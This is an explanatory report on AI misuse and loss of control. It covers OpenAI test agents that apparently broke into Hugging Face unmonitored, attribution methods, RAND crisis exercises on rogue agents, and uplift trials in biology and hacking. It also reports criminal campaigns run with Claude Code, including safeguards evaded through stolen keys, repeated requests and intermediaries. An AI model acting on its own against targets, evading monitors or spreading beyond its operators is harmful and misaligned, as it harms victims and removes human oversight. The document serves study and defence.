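Experts disagreed about how much to blame OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test in July 2026. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objects that talk of an AI system acting on its own takes some pressure off OpenAI, since switching off safeguards "is a human decision". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, calls the attack "almost entirely self-directed". Both descriptions can be accurate, because OpenAI set the conditions that allowed the models to choose the victim and the method themselves.

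Lemieux and Abouzeid make this division more precise with a theory of crime prevention that distinguishes a handler who restrains the offender, a manager who controls the place and a guardian who protects the target. At OpenAI, no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, and the internal software store they used gave them a way onto the internet. Hugging Face's security system picked up the signals but did not alert the staff on duty. OpenAI has since reported that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. Because the theory requires no view of the agents' motives, it is useful when investigators know what happened but disagree about why.

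### Telling a directed agent from an undirected one

Responders may have to act before they know which of these cases they are dealing with. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had reconstructed the timeline, but it did not know which model was responsible, or whether someone had removed the protections from a hosted model or was using an open-weight one. It wrote of an "attacker" and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as any victim of a crime might. OpenAI connected its own tests with the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

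These cases are difficult partly because directed and undirected agents can use the same techniques. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the attack was new in the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model", but not in the techniques used. A server's log records the use of a stolen password, but not whether a gang asked an agent to use it.

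The evidence is also divided between organisations. Chocron and colleagues point out that a victim can see the harmful actions and the accounts and addresses they came from, while the company that hosts the model can see the model's inputs and outputs and the customer's account. Neither can link the actions to the model's activity without the other's evidence. Investigators can usually make the link with legal orders and records from several companies, but each incident then requires a separate, slow investigation.

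Chocron and colleagues propose a faster method. An authorised investigator plants a distinctive marker in something the agent will read, such as an invented reference number in a reply to its message. The agent passes the text to its model, so the marker appears in the model vendor's logs. The investigator then gives the vendor the marker and a narrow time window, and the vendor searches for the account that received the marker. For criminals careful enough to filter out or rewrite unusual strings, they propose placing the signal in content that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call.

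The method works only if a vendor hosts the model and keeps logs. It cannot trace a gang that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, and it would probably fail with an agent that had copied its model onto stolen servers. Even when it works, it identifies only the account and does not establish motive. The account's owner may have ordered the attack or supervised the agent badly. A prompt injection from a web page may also have caused it, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists such injections among the causes of incidents. A guilty operator also has a reason to claim that the agent acted alone.

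Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore give two confidence ratings, one for whether an agent acted autonomously and one for the cause. They sort their incidents into 16 groups and have high confidence in the cause for only one, an academic experiment on price-setting. They are usually much surer that an agent acted autonomously, with some exceptions. For example, one agent published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. They have low confidence that this agent acted autonomously because its operator was anonymous and came forward only later.

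A developer with all the logs may still change its explanation of why a model acted as it did. In July 2026, Anthropic described its test intrusions as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. This revision took more than a month, even though nobody had doubted which models were responsible.

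### Why the response depends on the answer

Governments can threaten another state with retaliation and send the police after a gang. For a careless company, a phone call may be enough, because the company can stop its own agents. None of this would be enough against an agent that has spread beyond its operator's machines. Stopping it would require shutting down or isolating computers in many places, including countries whose governments would have to agree to help. If a government misjudges the cause, retaliation for an accident might start a conflict, and a search for a software fault would give a real attacker more time.

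Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report how people with government experience handled this choice in a crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months from spring 2025, each time with a different group of 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials, seven of them senior, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president in a crisis.

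In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are reported around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, which takes place a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown.

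In every session, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted an assertive response to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the attacker was a rogue AI agent, they thought the United States would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The players saw these options as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Fear of further attacks made them favour more aggressive action, which would be especially dangerous if they had the wrong suspect.

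Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They doubted, however, that the government could shut down such systems selectively, because it would need the cooperation of the companies that make and operate them. They wanted better ways to trace an agent to its owner and, separately, to determine whether an attack was accidental or intentional. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, for dealing with a rogue agent.

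The exercise shows how the choice looks to people who might have to make it, but not how likely the scenario is or whether any of the responses would work. RAND built the story around loss of control. It also told the players after one fictional week that the agents were uncontrolled, which might be the hardest fact to establish in a real crisis. The list of suspects treats terrorists and rogue agents as alternatives, but a terrorist could release an agent he could not stop, and the government would then have to pursue him and contain the agent at the same time.

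Another exercise in the same series, on a scenario called Viral Uplift, produced different priorities. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists proliferation monitoring, better biological surveillance, and more intelligence and counterintelligence among the proposed capabilities. A government that prepared only for that scenario would gain some useful warning systems but would still be unable to shut down compromised machines.

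RAND's July 2025 report on loss-of-control emergencies explains why governments might be slow to recognise one. Somani and colleagues found no clear agreement on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection depends on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with limited outside checks. The researchers also found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They consider firewalls and malware detection still essential, but say these may not contain a system that has already gained significant control over resources.

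In their report on loss of control, Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria. Developers should set escalation procedures, rehearse them and prepare containment measures that they can apply quickly. Governments should consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. Most of these measures would help whether or not a person had directed the agent.

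The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of warning levels that could help with the missing threshold. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in products already in use, or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work. Responders could use the scale to judge the urgency of a situation before they know its cause. But a criminal's AI agent might also conceal its actions and cause measurable harm, so a high level alone would not rule out a human attacker.

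Plans for responding to AI incidents are less developed than rules for reporting them. The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, says that California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). If an American official called Beijing about a runaway agent, the Chinese government would already recognise that kind of emergency, but the official might first have to convince it that the agent was not an American weapon.

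## How much AI helps a malicious individual or small group

Uplift is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with having only other tools. An attacker who uses AI doesn't necessarily get much uplift from it. The spies who used Claude in 2025, for example, were well resourced and might have broken into some of the same networks without it.

To measure uplift, researchers compare at least two groups, and the result depends on what they give the comparison group. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave that group an ordinary search engine. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection tested before releasing its model Beam whether it would help a novice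 more than Kimi K3, a model that people could already download. That comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether its own release makes things worse. But if every developer compares its model with the last one released, each release could add only a little while the total help available to attackers becomes large.

### Help at one stage and help at all of them

An attack requires someone to want to cause harm, make a plan, obtain the materials, do the skilled work and then deliver the result to the target. AI can contribute most directly to planning, which is mainly finding and organising information. It can suggest what to buy, but a supplier can still refuse the order. It can explain laboratory techniques and delivery methods, but someone has to carry them out. Intent normally comes from the person, although steady encouragement from AI might keep someone who is wavering from giving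 up.

A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows why the number of stages matters. Suppose that an attacker must get through all five stages and has a 50% chance of getting through each.

| Illustrative case | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 3.1% |
| AI multiplies the chance at every stage by 1.4 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 16.8% |
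| AI multiplies the chance at two stages by 1.4 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 6.1% |

Modest help at every stage makes the attacker more than five times as likely to succeed, while the same help at two stages only about doubles the chance. A study that measures uplift in planning alone could therefore be a poor guide to uplift for the whole attack, even if the researchers measured planning perfectly.

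The stages are unlikely to be equally difficult. If one of the five had only a 5% chance of success and the others stayed at 50%, the attacker would succeed about 0.3% of the time. AI that helped with the four easier stages would raise the overall chance to 1.2%, while AI that only brought the hard stage up to 50% would raise it to 3.1%. Much of the debate about biological weapons is about which stage is the hard one and whether a language model can help with it.

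The calculation also treats the stages as independent and allows only one attempt at each. Real attackers who fail may try again if they have the money and nobody has noticed them. A careful, persistent person will probably do better than average at every stage, with or without AI.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on the skilled work comes from a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

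The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which supplies to choose. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. All participants took a four-hour course in using such models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

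The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that forecasters they surveyed before the trial expected AI to help much more, typically predicting success rates of 27% with it and 12% without.

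The AI group did better on less demanding measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the share of participants who reached each step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get started and make more progress, but they still did not reliably finish within eight weeks.

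Using the models more did not predict success at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because video shows how to handle a flask better than text does. The AI group's opinion of how much the models helped fell during the trial, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

### What the null result can exclude

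A result of four people against five does not show that AI has no effect, because the AI group would have come out ahead if two more of its members had finished. For the main measure, Hong and colleagues estimated that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without it. The 95% interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, was 0.24 to 2.62. That range runs from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI making success more than two and a half times as likely.

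Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers added an analysis they had not planned in advance. They combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

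The upper end of that interval is the most useful number for policy. It makes a fivefold or tenfold improvement in a novice's success at such a task very unlikely, at least with mid-2025 models used in this way. A doubling remains possible, and could matter a great deal if enough people were trying. The interval is also consistent with no effect or a small reduction in success. The trial therefore does not prove that AI gives would-be attackers no help, and quoting the figure of 1.4 without the interval also goes beyond what the trial found.

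The trial was also less sensitive than intended. Its designers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Completion rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

If AI independently multiplied the chance of success at each of three tasks by 1.4, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. Hong and colleagues' model gave an estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence as a whole, again with a wide interval. This may be partly because the same capable people tend to succeed at every task, so help at one stage compounds less than in the table's illustrative calculation.

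Even a precise result would cover only part of an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants practise the steps separately without joining them into one project. A real attacker would also have to find premises and supplies while avoiding attention. But the trial was harder than a real attack in some ways, because an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home or ask a knowledgeable friend. A researcher who helped run the trial doesn't think anyone yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect, according to his reflections published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

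### Tacit knowledge

One common explanation for the low success rates is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill and judgement that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If this is the main obstacle, a beginner would still end up with contaminated samples even with perfect instructions from a model.

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is the usual historical example. It had money, its own facilities and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried to produce biological weapons and released material several times, without causing any known deaths. It had more success with the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, which its members released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. People who cite the case argue that if a well-funded organisation with trained scientists could fail with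 biological weapons, a lone beginner with a chatbot is unlikely to succeed.

This argument is reasonable, but a single failed programme cannot show how much of the failure came from a lack of practical skill. Accounts of Aum's biological work usually blame a mixture of bad choices, poor technique and disorganisation. A good adviser might have corrected some of the bad choices, but would not have given the members practical skill and might not have persuaded their leaders to take the advice.

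SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological threats, thinks people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, which many students and amateurs acquire every year.

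The laboratory trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn the skills from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. But very few people completed the whole sequence, even with eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and no need to hide. Students who learn these techniques on a degree course also have teachers, a large advantage over someone working alone and in secret.

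A closer look at the trial's failures makes the tacit-knowledge explanation less convincing. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a collection, a step that participants can do entirely on a computer.

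By the new count, only 29 people in the AI group had used both the right pieces and the right method. The original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people succeeded in the laboratory, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. The models had often given incorrect advice, so many participants had failed before their practical skill mattered. The original count had therefore made the evidence that practical skill was the obstacle look stronger than it was.

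Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people with the wrong pieces would have succeeded with the right ones. The 29 may also have been the more able participants. Still, the finding changes what to expect from better models, because developers are actively working to fix bad advice, while even good advice would not supply a missing manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This is plausible, but better answers to the old questions do not show that a new group of novices would succeed in a laboratory.

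### Planning and work on a computer

AI makes a much larger difference to computer-based tasks than to laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices attempted eight sets of computer-based biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That entire interval lies above the one from the laboratory trial. This study measured accuracy and the trial measured completed laboratory work, but the contrast fits the view that AI can supply information more easily than practical skill.

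Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than when novices used them. The participants did not know how to get the best answers from the models, or perhaps when to trust them. Better training might close this gap, or an agent might do so by carrying out the task itself with little more than the person's permission.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests biology agents on tasks that require several steps and the use of software tools. Leading models match or exceed human experts on these tasks. In one demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote and ran the instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. Such a robot removes some of the need for manual skill, but an attacker would have to own one or persuade someone to rent him one, and DNA assembly is only one step in a longer process.

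The Amazon study of CBRN weapons tested planning on a larger scale. Gupta and colleagues asked 527 non-experts to write attack plans for fictional scenarios, some with an unreleased AI model and some with a search engine. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios involved a lone attacker with $7,500. One group started with the model, while another wrote a plan without it and then used it to improve the plan. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

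Uplift counted as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for people who started with the model and for those who used it to revise. Only the radiological plans qualified. Biology showed the least uplift, and the specialists gave even the AI-assisted biological plans a low chance of working. On the lower of the two expert panels' average ratings, about 7% of these plans would have led to a successful release, compared with 23% in the radiological case.

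This rule makes false alarms less likely, but a model rated as giving "no material uplift" may still have had a real effect. In the chemical scenarios, for example, the model improved some operational parts of existing plans, but people who started from scratch with it did not show the same benefit. The ratings are also expert guesses about plans that nobody could ethically carry out. After the study, Amazon trained the model not to give the kinds of help it had given and updated its filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer crossed the thresholds in a repeat test. The first result therefore describes the model's capability without those protections and is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could obtain.

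Reflection's own trial provided less evidence. Participants planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work, and specialists compared the plans from Beam users with those from Kimi K3 users. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the sample was small and included a marked outlier, so the company could "only conclude" that neither model gave novices material uplift. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows, because uplift is hard to detect in a small sample with an outlier, and the trial leaves it uncertain whether there is any. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

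Older studies are a poor guide to current models because models have changed so much since then. In a RAND study from 2023–24, 15 teams planned biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. OpenAI's study of GPT-4, published in January 2024, also found no significant effect.

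#### People who already have some training

Most of these trials recruited beginners because they are so numerous, but beginners also have the most to learn. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields might use AI to fill a particular gap in their knowledge.

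Developers' tests provide some support for this. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which sets out the model's capabilities and risks, reported that biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-related planning task with the model as with the internet alone. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview again reported a significant advantage for PhD-level biologists, although the assessors did not consider even the best plans fully workable. These tests assessed written plans, and Anthropic ran them on its own models.

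Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with experts. METR considers such trials essential but much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success is harder to define when a team attempts something new. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models during it. METR proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. This schedule would not work for open-weight models, because it depends on the developer still being able to tighten safeguards if a trial later finds a problem.

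The lack of expert trials matters particularly for small groups. One member with the right training may be able to recognise bad advice that would have misled almost everyone in the Cambridge laboratory. Results from novices working alone are therefore a doubtful guide to what a group like Aum could do with a current model, although the group would still face the problems of materials and delivery.

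### Network attacks

An attack on a computer network needs no laboratory, and an AI agent can do most of the skilled work itself. A mistake is usually a minor setback, because the agent can try another approach within seconds. If physical work limits how much AI helps with biological attacks, AI should help more with attacks on networks.

AISI tests this with simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to complete, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

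A month later, a newer version of the same model finished the range in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also estimates growth in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both new models then exceeded that trend, but AISI had too few long tasks to measure by how much.

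These results show that a model can attack a small, badly protected network from start to finish. The ranges have no staff trying to stop the intruder, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. It also starts inside the network, so a gang would still need a way in. AISI therefore does not claim that the model could break into a well-defended organisation. But many organisations are poorly defended, and criminals can choose to target those.

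The ranges measure what a model can do when told to attack, but they don't compare people who have AI with people who don't. AISI commissioned RAND to run a trial of uplift, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people of different skill levels, half of whom had AI, a series of hacking challenges that included three complete attack chains.

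The results resemble those from the biology laboratory. AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain, and hardly anyone completed the harder ones. On the easiest chain, completion rose by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Novices gained most at the beginning. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, more motivation to continue, or both. This is some evidence that AI can affect persistence as well as competence.

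A model can finish a 32-step attack alone, yet people with AI struggle with shorter ones. Part of the reason is that RAND's participants used systems such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were at least several months older than the models that completed AISI's ranges. Safeguards also hindered them. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts to get an answer.

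The human user may also have been an obstacle. A novice who asks a chatbot for advice has to understand the answer, type the right command and describe what happened, whereas an agent connected to the network does all of this itself. AISI also found that models got further when it let them use more computation, so an attacker may be able to make up for a lack of skill by paying for more of it. For attacks like these, a trial of people asking a chatbot for help could greatly underestimate what the same people could achieve by handing the job to an agent.

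More recent models are stronger. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is the first model OpenAI has classified as having "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This capability goes well beyond attacking the undefended networks in AISI's ranges, although the classification is OpenAI's own.

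Vendors' safeguards can limit criminals' access to this capability. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions before the release, and RAND's trial suggests that refusals at least slow people down. Criminals can avoid these safeguards by using open-weight models, but those are less capable. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. It cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If they do, criminals who cannot get past a vendor's safeguards may later be able to get similar capability from an open-weight model.

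## Recorded misuse by criminals, extremists and other non-state actors

Most recorded misuse of AI by non-state actors is theft, fraud and extortion over computer networks. This fits the evidence that AI helps more with work on a computer than with physical work. Some violent attackers have also consulted chatbots while planning, but investigators have not publicly attributed any attack that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people to help from AI. Much of the record comes from AI companies, which see only what happens on their own services.

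### The intrusion into Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one or more attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into at least nine Mexican federal and state agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, investigated the intrusion and published a technical report in April. Press accounts of its findings differ on the number of attackers. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* describes a single hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group.

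Claude Code executed about 75% of the remote commands in the attack on Mexican government agencies, according to SC Media. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, adds that GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data. Another security company, Check Point, counts the intrusion among attacks that AI executed autonomously. According to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, the attacker set tasks and left the tools to work out the steps. Gambit's account gives the human a larger role. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that the attacker combined manual techniques with automation, which greatly reduced the time needed. AI made the attack faster, but its share of the commands doesn't show whether the attacker would have failed without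 it.

The accounts agree on the kind of harm but not on its size. Live Science lists 195 million identity and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records, while Check Point's total is about 400 million, including patient and electoral records. Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so neither figure can be a count of living victims. The reported number of agencies also fell, from ten plus a financial institution in the first reports to nine in later ones. The theft still exposed a large part of Mexico's population to fraud, and the attacker took over hundreds of internal systems.

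### Criminals and activists in company reports

AI companies publish most of the other detailed cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware, and a large extortion operation that relied on Claude Code. In the extortion case, Claude helped decide which data to steal and used the victims' financial records to set the ransom, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

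A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists four that Anthropic attributes to criminals, a private business or an activist. In each case, Anthropic established the facts itself and banned the accounts.

| Actor | What AI contributed | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-extortion collective | Agents did nearly all the work in one intrusion into a software provider | Theft of data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers; in another case, theft of more than a terabyte from a technology company |
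| One French-speaking hacktivist | Helped to develop an attack, coordinate agents and build a search engine for stolen data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations; publication of a site where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement |
| A Russian-speaking, financially motivated attacker | Agents searched for weaknesses and tried to exploit them without supervision | Theft of an AI vendor's access keys, then attacks on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days |
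| A China-based studio that made dating apps | Ran more than 4,700 invented personas | At least 25,000 people talked to the personas within two weeks, on apps that advertised human contact |

The hacktivist's campaign is the strongest evidence that AI can let one person do a team's work, because it combined intrusion, data processing and software development. It harmed people who had only supported a political party or donated to one. The advantage for the dating apps was volume, with Claude sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, far more than the studio's paid staff could have written. The studio still needed real people for the video calls that made the apps look authentic.

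Anthropic found no entirely new technique in any of the cyber operations. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and fraudulent emails, as criminals did before AI, but they worked faster and against more victims at once. In one intrusion, an attacker went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the stolen data. Anthropic notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious cases, so the degree of autonomy is a poor measure of the damage.

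Several attackers stole access keys from legitimate customers and used AI through those accounts to run attacks at the customers' expense. The hacktivist's campaign used only stolen keys for a month, while the ShinyHunters affiliates and the Russian-speaking attacker switched to victims' keys once they had obtained them. Such theft makes identity checks a weaker defence against misuse, because the vendor may find a respectable company behind the account an attacker is using.

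Anthropic concludes that criminal groups and state-sponsored ones now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication. Its cases support the narrower claim that some small groups can now run campaigns that used to need many skilled operators. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. Its analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 is broader but less detailed. About two thirds of those accounts had used AI to write malware and other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This figure covers only accounts Anthropic caught and doesn't measure how many of the attacks succeeded.

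OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers were mostly using its models to speed up familiar methods. A month later, Google reported malware that called a language model while running, though some of it was still experimental. Both reports include state-linked groups as well as criminals, and predate the models that made the largest gains in hacking tests.

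### Cases with a possible link to a state

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 is harder to classify. It targeted about 50 organisations around the world, including government agencies. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates at a Chinese university. Anthropic describes the operation as espionage and says the group collected material in line with state intelligence priorities, but does not name a government sponsor. The group may have been working for a state, hoping to sell to one or building a reputation.

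The figure of 50 also counts targets, not successful intrusions. Anthropic says the group stole student data from an education company, accessed a retailer's systems and retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. The Straits Times writes that the group's agents discovered more than a dozen unknown vulnerabilities in a month, but Anthropic calls these findings "possible".

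States were more clearly behind other prominent cases. Anthropic links an operation against Ukrainian and European government bodies to Russian state espionage, and the 2025 GTG-1002 campaign was also state-sponsored, so neither case is strong evidence about gangs.

The weapons cases are mixed as well. In northern Yemen, a cell used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. Anthropic does not name the group, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* identifies it as the Houthis, an armed movement that governs much of northern Yemen. Calling the Houthis a non-state actor is therefore legally correct but a little misleading in practice. In Russia, a team, probably of freelancers, used Claude to build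 software for a swarm of attack drones. The team claimed to have state funding, but Anthropic could not verify this.

#### The biology cases

Anthropic also published five biology cases, which it believes to be the first such disclosure by any private company. Two involved research that could make viruses more dangerous. One was work on the chikungunya virus, planned for a military research institute, and the other was work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In the third case, Claude drafted a grant application on how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system. The last two concerned toxins and venoms and had largely medical aims. The users were working scientists, most with links to state institutions or programmes, and they or their suppliers had got round Anthropic's regional restrictions.

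The amount of help varied. Anthropic's filters blocked the original chikungunya request, but Claude later helped edit some of the research documents. The bird flu researcher could use only older, weaker models, which Anthropic thinks gave mainly clerical help. In the smallpox-related case, a more capable model drafted the whole application in about an hour, and the filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

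These cases are not evidence of bioterrorism, although The Straits Times discusses them under that heading. Anthropic says of those involved that it does "not assert that they intended harm", and that the cases do not indicate an imminent biological threat. The cases do show that a vendor often cannot tell defensive research from weapon preparation by reading the requests, and that people who badly want a restricted model will find intermediaries who sell access to it. A terrorist group with a plausible scientific cover might also get access this way.

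### Violence after consulting a chatbot

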